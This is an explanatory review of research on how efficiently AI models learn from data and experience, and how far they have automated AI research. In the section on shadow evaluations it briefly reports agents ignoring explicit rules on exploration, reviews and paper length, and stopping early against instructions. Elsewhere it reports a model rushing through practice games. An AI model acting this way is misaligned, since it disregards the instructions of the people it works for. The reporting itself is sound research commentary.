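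Qin and colleagues are more pessimistic about large models. By their formula, unlimited repetition would be worth about four times the original data to a model with 600 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. If the formula holds at 70 billion parameters, repetition would be worth only a little over half the original data. The two teams also disagree about whether repetition becomes more or less useful as a model gets more data for its size. Chai and Xiong read the value of a repeated token directly from measured results, while Qin and colleagues infer it from a fitted formula, where small errors can make a large difference. The largest models in either study had about 2 billion parameters, so neither study establishes how repetition would affect a frontier model.

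Paraphrasing adds some variety. Qin and colleagues had a small language model rewrite each document up to 16 times, for instance as a table or a list of questions and answers. Training on the rewrites worked better than repeating the original documents for the smallest models they trained, but worse for larger ones. Some of the benefit may have come from what the rewriting model had learned from other text.

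### Many models instead of one

Kim and colleagues saved more data by training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions, a method called ensembling. Each model started from different random parameters and saw the text in a different order. This may work because a single model tends to learn one of several useful patterns, and different models learn different ones. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much data. Extrapolating to infinitely many models of infinite size, they estimated that this figure would rise to 5.17.

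A company wouldn't have to run the whole ensemble for every customer. The researchers had the ensemble's eight models write new text, mixed it with the original and trained one small model on the mixture. That model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage over a single model of the same small size. When only one model wrote the new text, a new model of the same size and design even did better than the one that wrote it.

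They also tried the method on a pretrained Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using it as the starting point for an ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. The ensemble averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, against 39.2 per cent for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. Kim and colleagues describe this as a 17.5-fold reduction in data. However, the larger run used settings from an earlier paper, and these worked poorly for the 4-billion-token run. Smaller batches raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent before any text was repeated or any models were combined. A better-tuned run on all 73 billion tokens might have made the reduction considerably smaller.

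In February 2026, Q Labs, an AI research company, started a public contest on this problem, *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026). Entrants train on the same 100 million tokens, about 75 million words, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. The first entry scored 3.402 and cost about $12 to train. In March, Q Labs announced that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had learned as much from those tokens as a standard model would normally learn from a billion. Mandal, Berman and colleagues increased this tenfold data saving to 12.9 times in *q0* (2026).

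Their method saves several versions of a model during one long training run instead of training every member of the ensemble from scratch. It raises the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) to push the model away from its current solution, then lowers it to let the model settle, and saves a copy. Each version also learns to imitate the previous version's predictions. A program then tests the versions on additional text and gives more weight to those that are useful together. The best result took 960 passes through the training text.

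Saving this much data takes a lot of compute. Q Labs' record from April scored 3.001, close to a result that Mandal and colleagues rate as a twelvefold saving. The record run took 68 hours on 32 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly 27,000 times the compute of a single pass with a standard model. Training that standard model on twelve times as much text would take 12 times the compute of a single pass, or 144 times if the model were also twelve times as large. The twelvefold saving in text therefore required roughly 200 to 2,000 times as much compute as training on more text would have.

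But some of the progress took little extra compute. In the division that limits training to one hour on eight chips, entrants lowered the loss from 3.402 to 3.195 in two months, about half the improvement made in the unlimited division. The entry that reached 3.195 trained for only a quarter longer than the first entry. The gains came from many small changes, such as shuffling the text between passes and averaging the parameters from different points in training. Automated researchers could do a lot of this work, since each attempt takes little compute and a computer can score it.

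The resulting models are still weak. Mandal and colleagues' best ensemble answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams, on which guessing would score about 25 per cent. Q Labs chose a small amount of text to keep experiments affordable, and says it is an open question whether the winning techniques will work at larger scale. Kim and colleagues' fits suggest that their savings would persist with more text, but they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens. If a 12.9-fold saving carried over to a 40-trillion-token training set, the model would still need about 3 trillion tokens, some 15,000 times a person's lifetime total.

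### Training text that computers write

A model can also learn from relationships between documents. Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, even when several discuss the same idea. Yang and colleagues introduced a method called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining in 2025. A program finds pairs of similar documents in the training collection, and a model learns to write one document in each pair from the other. The model then writes new documents for the whole collection. To do this well, it has to identify a document's subject and write about it in a different way.

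Yang and colleagues trained models with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens, far more than in the Slowrun contest. Training on the generated documents achieved up to about 60 per cent of the improvement in question answering that came from 20 times as much real text. Unlike paraphrasing with an outside model, this method generates text with a model trained on the same collection. It still needs another model to identify similar documents, and compute to generate the new text.

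Other training data contain no language. Lee and colleagues (2026) used cellular automata, grids of cells in which a simple rule determines each cell's next state from its neighbours. They chose a new random rule for each example, so the model could predict the next state only by working out the rule from the earlier states. They also discarded examples that were too regular or too chaotic. Models trained on 160 million tokens of these data before ordinary text reached a given level of performance 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as models trained only on text. Their final perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was up to 6 per cent lower.

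Training first on the automata worked better than training first on ten times as many tokens of web text. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the parts of the model that relate tokens to each other. The models had apparently learned a general skill of finding rules in their input. Training on the automata first saved both data and compute, so saving one doesn't always require more of the other. But a gain of 1.6 times is tiny compared with the gap between models and people.

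### Learning inside a simulator

A model that learns by acting can learn from less real experience by building a simulator of its surroundings and practising there. EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues described in 2024, does this for video games. As it plays, it learns to predict what each move will lead to. Before each move, it tries several possibilities in its simulator and spends the most effort on the promising ones. It also goes back over old games with its improved simulator, so it can learn more from the same experience.

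In a standard test on 26 Atari games, the program gets about two hours of play per game. On a scale where the human reference score is 1, it averaged 2.43, with a median of 1.29. These figures hide very uneven results:

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
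| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

The program beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games. Most of its big wins came in games that reward quick reactions and give points often. It did badly in games where the player has to explore a maze or make a long series of moves before scoring. A simulator built from two hours of play can't include places the player never reached, while people start with ideas about where to look. In nine games, no program in the comparison matched the human score.

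Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) learned Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It first learned to predict the video, then practised inside its own predictions, and became the first program to obtain diamonds in the game without playing it during training. An earlier approach that imitated human players used 100 times as much data and did much worse. Dreamer 4 also learned most of what the controls do when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the player's key presses and mouse movements. Even so, 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time work, much longer than most new players would need.

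Byrnes objects to using this kind of practice to explain how people learn. Someone replaying a memory is mostly not paying attention to anything else, so the replay takes time they could have spent gathering new data. A data centre, however, can run any number of simulations alongside real experience. The method could therefore be very useful for AI without having much to do with the brain.

AI researchers already use scaling laws to predict the results of large training runs from small ones, which gives them a simple substitute for their most expensive experiments. Videau and colleagues fitted their formula to smaller runs and predicted the losses of three much larger ones with an average error of 0.7 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent for the ordinary scaling law. Such predictions could make scarce data less of a problem for automated researchers. But the formula predicts only loss, and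 a new training method needs its own set of small runs. The formula also can't reveal a problem that first appears in large models.

### Two trends that are easy to confuse

Changes in how much data models need to learn are much harder to measure than changes in how much they cost to train. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts gains from both better data and better algorithms as gains in compute efficiency. Epoch's dashboard gives yearly growth rates for training compute and chip performance per dollar (up 49 per cent a year since 2023), but not for software or sample efficiency.

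Patel and Han's comparison suggests that much of the past gain in software may have come from better text. Epoch judges that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. Developers train these models on huge numbers of scored attempts, so even if the models save a lot of compute, they may still need as much practice as before.

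The contest results are better evidence that sample efficiency can improve, because every entrant has the same text. But they can't provide a yearly rate of improvement for frontier models, because the contest is less than a year old and its savings are measured against a simple model that made one pass through the text. Frontier developers may already use some of the winning techniques without saying so, but the ones that need a lot of compute were hardly worth using while adding text was cheaper.

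If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and companies increase model size and data in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, they will need about 2.2 times as much data each year. A one-time 5.17-fold cut in the data needed would offset about two years of that growth, and a 12.9-fold cut about three. Companies could therefore adopt every method in this section and still use more data each year than the year before.

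## How well current models learn from a few tries

Using less training data helps a company build a model, but an automated researcher would also have to learn from the first few results of experiments nobody has run before. The most useful comparison therefore gives a trained model and an educated adult the same unfamiliar problem and the same number of attempts. Several groups made roughly this comparison in 2026, mostly with games, and the results changed a lot during the year.

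### What a model carries from one try to the next

Between training runs, a model can learn only from its context. A program called a harness sends the model its task, carries out the actions the model chooses and adds the results to the context. When the model tries again, it can read what happened the first time. When the context fills up on a long task, the harness replaces older material with a summary, which is called compaction. Many harnesses also let the model write notes to files, which survive compaction and can carry over to a later session.

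Summaries and notes lose information. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz quotes Patel's 2025 complaint that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, often undid a hard-won optimisation because the summary had omitted the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggests putting the reason in a code comment, where the model will see it again. That should work for a reason that fits in a sentence, but an intuition for which experiments are worth running is harder to write down.

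The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting after very few cases. He thinks AIs are worse than people at judging their own results and at learning from each one. But he sees these as differences of degree, and thinks AIs are improving at both.

The data company Snorkel AI publishes results for Continual Learning Bench that give an idea of how much is lost when a model works from notes instead of its full history. The test has six sequences of related tasks, in areas such as database queries and demand forecasting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned an average reward of 0.196 with its full history in context, but only 0.132 with a notepad. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* concludes that plain in-context learning beats dedicated memory products. That is true of total reward,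 but on the separate measure of how much a system gains from experience, GPT-5.4 did better with the memory product Mem0 (0.224) than with plain context (0.189).

### Ten playthroughs of an obscure board game

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 1, 2026) introduced the test EBR-bench. It uses Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game in which the player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised good strategies in training. One playthrough covers the first five days of the game's story, takes a person two to four hours and offers 21 objectives.

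The model gets the rules, a card database and a map, and plays the same five days repeatedly while keeping notes. In the July version it played 10 or 30 times, and only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted, so it could use the others to experiment. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs. They stayed far below an experienced human player, who achieved 20 objectives. Newer models beat older ones only because they played better from the start.

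The models' main weakness was managing fatigue, which in this game removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and gets about 15 rounds in a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got 7.7 rounds, not many more than the 5.3 that random play would give.

The models also experimented too little. A player builds a new deck before each playthrough, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. There are 32 broad types of deck, but every model used a single type in at least half of its practice games, and some never tried a second. Gemini 3.1 Pro rushed through its last four practice games to get to the ones that counted. When Epoch AI gave the models an experienced player's advice, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, though a more explicit guide later helped more. The models therefore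 struggled both to find the right lessons and to apply lessons that somebody else had written down.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes how Epoch paid 15 people with varying experience of the game to learn it under similar conditions between mid-July and mid-August. Each played up to 10 times through a text interface, and the last two playthroughs counted. Two people dropped out early. The best human score so far is 21 out of 21.

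Epoch also began to measure learning separately from skill. It takes the better of a model's scores on the last two of ten playthroughs, then subtracts the better of its scores when it has only two playthroughs and must do its best from the start. In July the difference was close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one version of the experiment, and other leading models had gained two or three.

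On October 7, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which let it avoid most of the trouble with fatigue and travel. The best human participant had used the same card, and earlier models had played it without discovering what it could do. Epoch banned the card because it wanted to measure how well models learn the whole game, not whether they find "one weird trick". The ban makes sense for a benchmark, but in AI research a company would hope to find a trick that removes most of the difficulties.

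A further update followed the November release of Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou writes that these two models and Gemini 4 Neon are the first to improve substantially over 10 playthroughs. Opus 5.5 had already gained five objectives, so "first" presumably refers to the standard version of the test.

"Almost as much as humans" describes how much the models improve. Epoch measures improvement differently for people because it can't make a person learn the game twice. It subtracts the better score of the person's first two playthroughs from the better score of the last two. People knew that the early playthroughs didn't count, which may have lowered their starting scores and made their improvement look larger, but participants who already knew the game had less to learn. The comparison is still unusually direct, because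 people and models get the same number of games.

The results also depend on the harness. In August, Epoch AI compared compaction at 250,000 tokens and at a much higher limit. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points better with the lower limit, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points worse. Each difference equals between two and three objectives, as much as most leading models had gained from practice by October. In July, outside auditors found that the models' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. They suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it is testing.

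### Games without instructions

Unlike Earthborne Rangers, which comes with a rulebook, other tests leave the player to work out the rules, and early in 2026 models did very badly at them. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 popular phone and computer games and gave people and models two minutes of play at each. The best model reached 8.5 per cent of the median human score. Models were weakest at games that required memory, planning or working out how the game behaves.

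ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet (2026) introduced in March, consists of turn-based games with no instructions. Players have to find out what their actions do and what the goal is. People could solve every game, while the best AI systems at the time scored below 1 per cent. Scores then rose quickly, according to *Results*, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, which runs the test. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 per cent in early July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent two weeks later, and GPT-6 scored 99.95 per cent in September. In November, GPT-6.2 scored 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.1 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7 per cent.

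The test also counts actions, which makes it a measure of sample efficiency. About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that even AIs able to solve the games would need many more actions than people. In the 2018 browser-game experiment by Dubey and colleagues, a program with no earlier training needed more than a thousand times as many moves as people.

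Counting actions doesn't measure how much a model reasons between them. A model can write pages of reasoning before each move, so some of its efficiency comes from using computation in place of experience. An AI company would want to do the same when each experiment is a large training run. The games are also easier than research in one important way, because the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. In research, results can differ by chance, so someone with six mixed results first has to work out which differences are real.

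GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on what it could retain from earlier moves. In the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other set-up also preserves its internal reasoning between moves and uses OpenAI's own compaction in long games.

| Reasoning effort | Own notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
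| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model could solve almost everything at any level of effort when its reasoning was preserved, but it failed more than a third of the test even at maximum effort when it had only its notes. Evidently, it could learn these games but lost much of what it had learned when it had to rely on its own notes.

### Half a day on one problem

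*EdgeBench*, which the Chinese technology company ByteDance published in July 2026, tests learning on work that is closer to research. Its 134 tasks include analysing scientific data, speeding up large programs and writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Each task takes human experts 57 hours on average. A model works for at least 12 hours, runs its own tests, and can submit its work to a judge that scores it against hidden criteria.

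Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far follows a log-sigmoid curve, an S-shape when time is on a logarithmic scale:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

S(t) is the score after t hours, S_max is the ceiling the score approaches, t_mid is the time to get halfway there, and β determines how abruptly the score rises. The formula fits all five models tested almost perfectly. When fitted to only the first 6.5 hours, it predicts the scores for the rest of the 12 hours to within a point.

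Claude Opus 4.8 learned quickly at first and then nearly stopped. It averaged 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve. Solving the formula for these three scores gives a ceiling of about 54 points, with half of that reached in about 50 minutes. By the same curve, another 12 hours would add only about 1.5 points.

ByteDance's researchers explain the curve by modelling a task as a network of parts, in which solving one part makes its neighbours easier. Progress is slow at the start, when there is little to build on, and at the end, when little is left to solve. If x is the share already solved, the rate of progress is proportional to x(1 − x). They also assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the searching required, so that progress depends on the logarithm of time, which completes the formula. The good fit only weakly supports these assumptions,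 because three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with errors of about 0.40 points against 0.39. Progress on individual tasks doesn't follow the curve closely, and often shows long plateaus and sudden jumps.

Even without learning anything, a model that kept trying would raise its best score through luck. To test for this, the researchers had Opus 4.8 spend 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, either in one continuous run or in six separate two-hour attempts with nothing carried over. The continuous run averaged 43.0 points and the best of the separate attempts averaged 36.1, so accumulated experience was worth about seven points.

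They also estimate that learning speed doubles about every three months. They chose 18 tasks on which models' first attempts all scored around 7 points out of 100, and measured how many points each model gained in two hours. The gain grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A larger share of newer models' submissions improved on the previous best, so more frequent attempts don't explain the trend. But this measure tracks points gained per hour, not how much experience a model needs, and the gain can't keep doubling for long because scores can't exceed 100.

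Models may still need many attempts. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the published analysis of the first detection of gravitational waves. It raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0 over 12 hours and 224 submissions, only 27 of which improved it by at least a tenth of a point. Making hundreds of attempts is practical only when experiments are cheap, so the action counts in ARC-AGI-3 are more encouraging for expensive research than this result is.

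### Keeping what the model has learned

The best models can now learn an unfamiliar game from less experience than a typical person needs. However, they gained this ability through training on vast amounts of data, and weaker models mostly lack it. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test, but only 2.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Companies may also have trained their best models on many similar games. If so, the ability comes from that extra data and might not extend far beyond games. The improvement on EBR-bench, a very different game, is some evidence that it extends to other kinds of game.

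In-context learning can therefore replace further training when a lesson fits in the context. For example, GPT-6 Astra recorded the rules of a puzzle game in a few lines of its own shorthand. None of these tests requires learning anything close to Byrnes's example of linear algebra, where each new concept builds on the last.

A company can reduce forgetting by giving the model a longer context. In *EdgeBench*, Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points more after 12 hours with a million-token context than with a 200,000-token one, even though it could save files in both cases. But a longer context only postpones the problem, and a more lasting solution is to put new experience into the model's parameters. In a reply quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes companies doing this crudely at first, with extra training every week and later every day. In 2025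 he gave even odds that AIs would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, while Patel gave the same odds for 2032. Kokotajlo bases his earlier date on the assumption that AIs will already be speeding up AI research by then and will help solve this problem.

An automated researcher might not need to remember anything for long. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on November 17, eleven weeks after GPT-6. If a company trains each new model on the records of its predecessor's projects, notes and long contexts only have to preserve lessons for a few months. But a lesson from two or three large training runs would appear only a few times in those records, so the company might have to turn it into many practice problems for the next model to learn it, or keep relying on notes.

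## How far data-hungry models have automated AI research

Research tasks vary in how many results they give a model to learn from. A model speeding up a program can write hundreds of versions and time each one, while a model choosing the subject of a paper gets one verdict, perhaps months later. If AI research requires learning from as little data as people do, current models should be far better at speeding up programs than at choosing subjects. Measurements published in 2026 mostly fit that prediction, but in one test a model made better use of a limited number of experiments than human experts did.

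### Work that a computer can score

Anthropic gives every new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The model can time every attempt, so it doesn't have to learn much from each one.

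Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores were measured on a scale from 0 per cent, the weak model's performance alone, to 100 per cent, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. The agents reached 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, ten times the researchers' total if each worked 40 hours, so the extra work may explain much of the difference. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

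In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. No training data contained this proof, so a model can help discover something new without learning from as little data as people do. But mathematics provides plenty of feedback, because a proof checker can find a model's mistakes as often as needed.

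### Everyday work at AI companies

Researchers spend much of their day on smaller jobs that have no ready-made score. OpenAI reported that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026, double the rate in March. According to Udinmwen, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs finished models for users. Ease of scoring can't fully explain this gap, since a computer can test and time inference code too.

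These rates depend on what researchers choose to hand over, presumably work they think an agent can do. For its September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether each session had succeeded, and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. In more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months, a person had to intervene at least once. By mid-August, the research staff's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, but very little of what they wrote was high-level planning. This is weak evidence that agents seldom plan, because a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out.

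METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

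The trend is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR tested would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A tenfold increase in the horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

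Models can complete much longer tasks in METR's tests than at work. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, which suggests that the length of task they complete half the time is about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the lengths of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, and found that estimates based on METR's measurements were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

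Some of this gap may come from learning. Test tasks must be fairly self-contained so that outsiders can attempt them, while company tasks can depend on code and past decisions that only the staff know. A researcher who knows the code may need three hours for a job that would take an outsider several days. An agent starts each session with an outsider's knowledge, plus whatever notes and code it can read.

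### Whether progress has sped up

Faster work on individual tasks does not necessarily make a whole company faster. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, until late October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees to find out whether it had done so there. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises their conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If that means 80 per cent of the extra pace, other changes alone would have raised the pace by a fifth, and AI would have raised that faster pace by another two-thirds.

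METR's estimate is very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement is an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models since October 2025 as in the 19 months before. Other analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

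METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would keep progress from speeding up further over the next year. This would be useful evidence about whether a shortage of training data will hold Anthropic back, but outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) confirms that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where models have plenty of feedback.

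Google DeepMind gave a different account in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. But in an interview published at the end of November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. Both statements could be true if AI has helped the company release models sooner without yet making the index rise faster.

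### Forty hours on one chip

None of these company figures measures how much a model learns from each experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes much closer. It tested models and human experts on the same eight AI research problems, in areas such as choosing pretraining data and protecting a model against hostile prompts. The person or model being tested only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate agent running Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the code, ran it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reported back. The experiments could use 40 hours of chip time in total. Time spent thinking between experiments didn't count toward those 40 hours, but it did count toward an overall limit of 120 hours.

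The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field before starting. At least two experts tried each problem, and the models were compared with the best attempt.

Jaffe and Sherburn measure a model's advantage by dividing the chip time the expert needed to reach a result by the chip time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At that ratio, the model gets as far in about 17 hours of chip time as the expert got in 40. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip, while an expert's cost $9,123.

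They call this ratio a measure of compute efficiency, but it measures how much experimenting a researcher has to do, not the compute needed to train Opus 5.5. That is closer to sample efficiency, though not the same, because a researcher can save chip time by choosing experiments that need less of it as well as by learning more from each one.

The result seriously weakens the argument that models need many more experiments than people to make progress in research. It is also recent. OpenAI's o1 scored only 0.07, and the ratio for the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the models' final results, measured against the expert's result, has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period with no sign of a recent acceleration. So the sudden progress since December has been in how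 soon models reach a given result.

Models got these results mostly by combining known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn used Claude Fable 5 to classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None contained a component new to the research literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. The experts didn't invent anything either, but combined published methods in 72 per cent of their submissions, tuned an existing one in 20 per cent and modified one in 8 per cent. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to develop a new idea, so the test can't show whether people are better at it.

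More thinking seems to reduce the need for experiments. Claude Opus 5 used chip time more efficiently at higher reasoning settings. In one version, the researchers made it keep working until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It then began to predict results and set conditions for stopping experiments early. This version was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version at its highest setting, though the gain was small enough that it may be due to chance, and it cost 53 per cent more.

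Experts were still better at interpreting results. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time.

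### When nobody keeps score

In the main test, both the models and the experts could see a score after each submission. For four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn also ran a version that told the models only that a score existed, not how it was calculated. Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, the drops could be due to chance. The experts, who had seen their scores, might also have lost just as much efficiency without them.

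In this version, both models nearly always built their own tests. Opus 5 often used public datasets chosen to resemble the hidden one. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly. A bad test can mislead a model no matter how many experiments it runs.

METR asked models to design tests of AI and had its own researchers judge the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But METR describes the performance of newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

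The least structured test so far, reported in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), covers entire research projects. The researchers behind two unpublished AI papers listed the main questions their papers answered. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent follows a study that people have already done but that it can't find online. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

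The researchers spent more than 100 hours reading the agents' logs and describe five failings:

- The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after tests on poor or synthetic data.
- Both stopped hours early with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent, although they could see what was left and had instructions to use it.
- Their own AI reviews raised many of the objections that the experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and carrying on.
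- They gave up their most ambitious aims on the first day and never fundamentally changed course after that.
- They ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to get reviews and how long the paper could be.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the core team is known for its views on self-improving AI, and they recruited co-authors with other views. A reader said several of the failings, such as poor budgeting, could come from OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, rather than the models. The study also predates GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5.

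### Poor learning or poor judgement

Several of these failings don't look like poor sample efficiency. If the agents needed many more results than a person does, we would expect them to run out of budget before they had enough, but they left most of it unused. And learning a page limit that is in the instructions doesn't take many examples.

When the agent dropped a good idea after testing it on poor data, it drew a firm conclusion from too little evidence, which is almost the opposite of learning slowly. Fable 5.1 made a similar mistake when it trusted single runs. This could be called poor sample efficiency in a broader sense, since learning well from a few results includes knowing how little they prove. But more data would help only if the agent realised it needed more.

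Some of the researchers behind the shadow evaluations think the agents didn't change course because they lacked creativity. Others think the agents became locked into their early conclusions and couldn't make use of criticism. Giving the half-finished project to a fresh agent, with the data and the reviews but without the earlier conclusions, would help to settle this. If the fresh agent found a better direction, lock-in would be the more likely cause, and companies could fix much of the problem by restarting their agents more often.

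Poor sample efficiency during training might still have caused the models' bad judgement. After a handful of projects, a doctoral student can learn to pace the work and abandon weak ideas, whereas a model may need thousands of projects. Six-day projects with expert reviews are much scarcer than coding exercises with automatic tests. In that case, companies could improve the models' judgement by paying for more practice, even if models still couldn't learn from as little data as people do. METR's results on designing tests are consistent with this, because the models improved within a year while still needing large amounts of data. But these results cover only one type of task, so they are weak evidence of how much practice good judgement would take in general.

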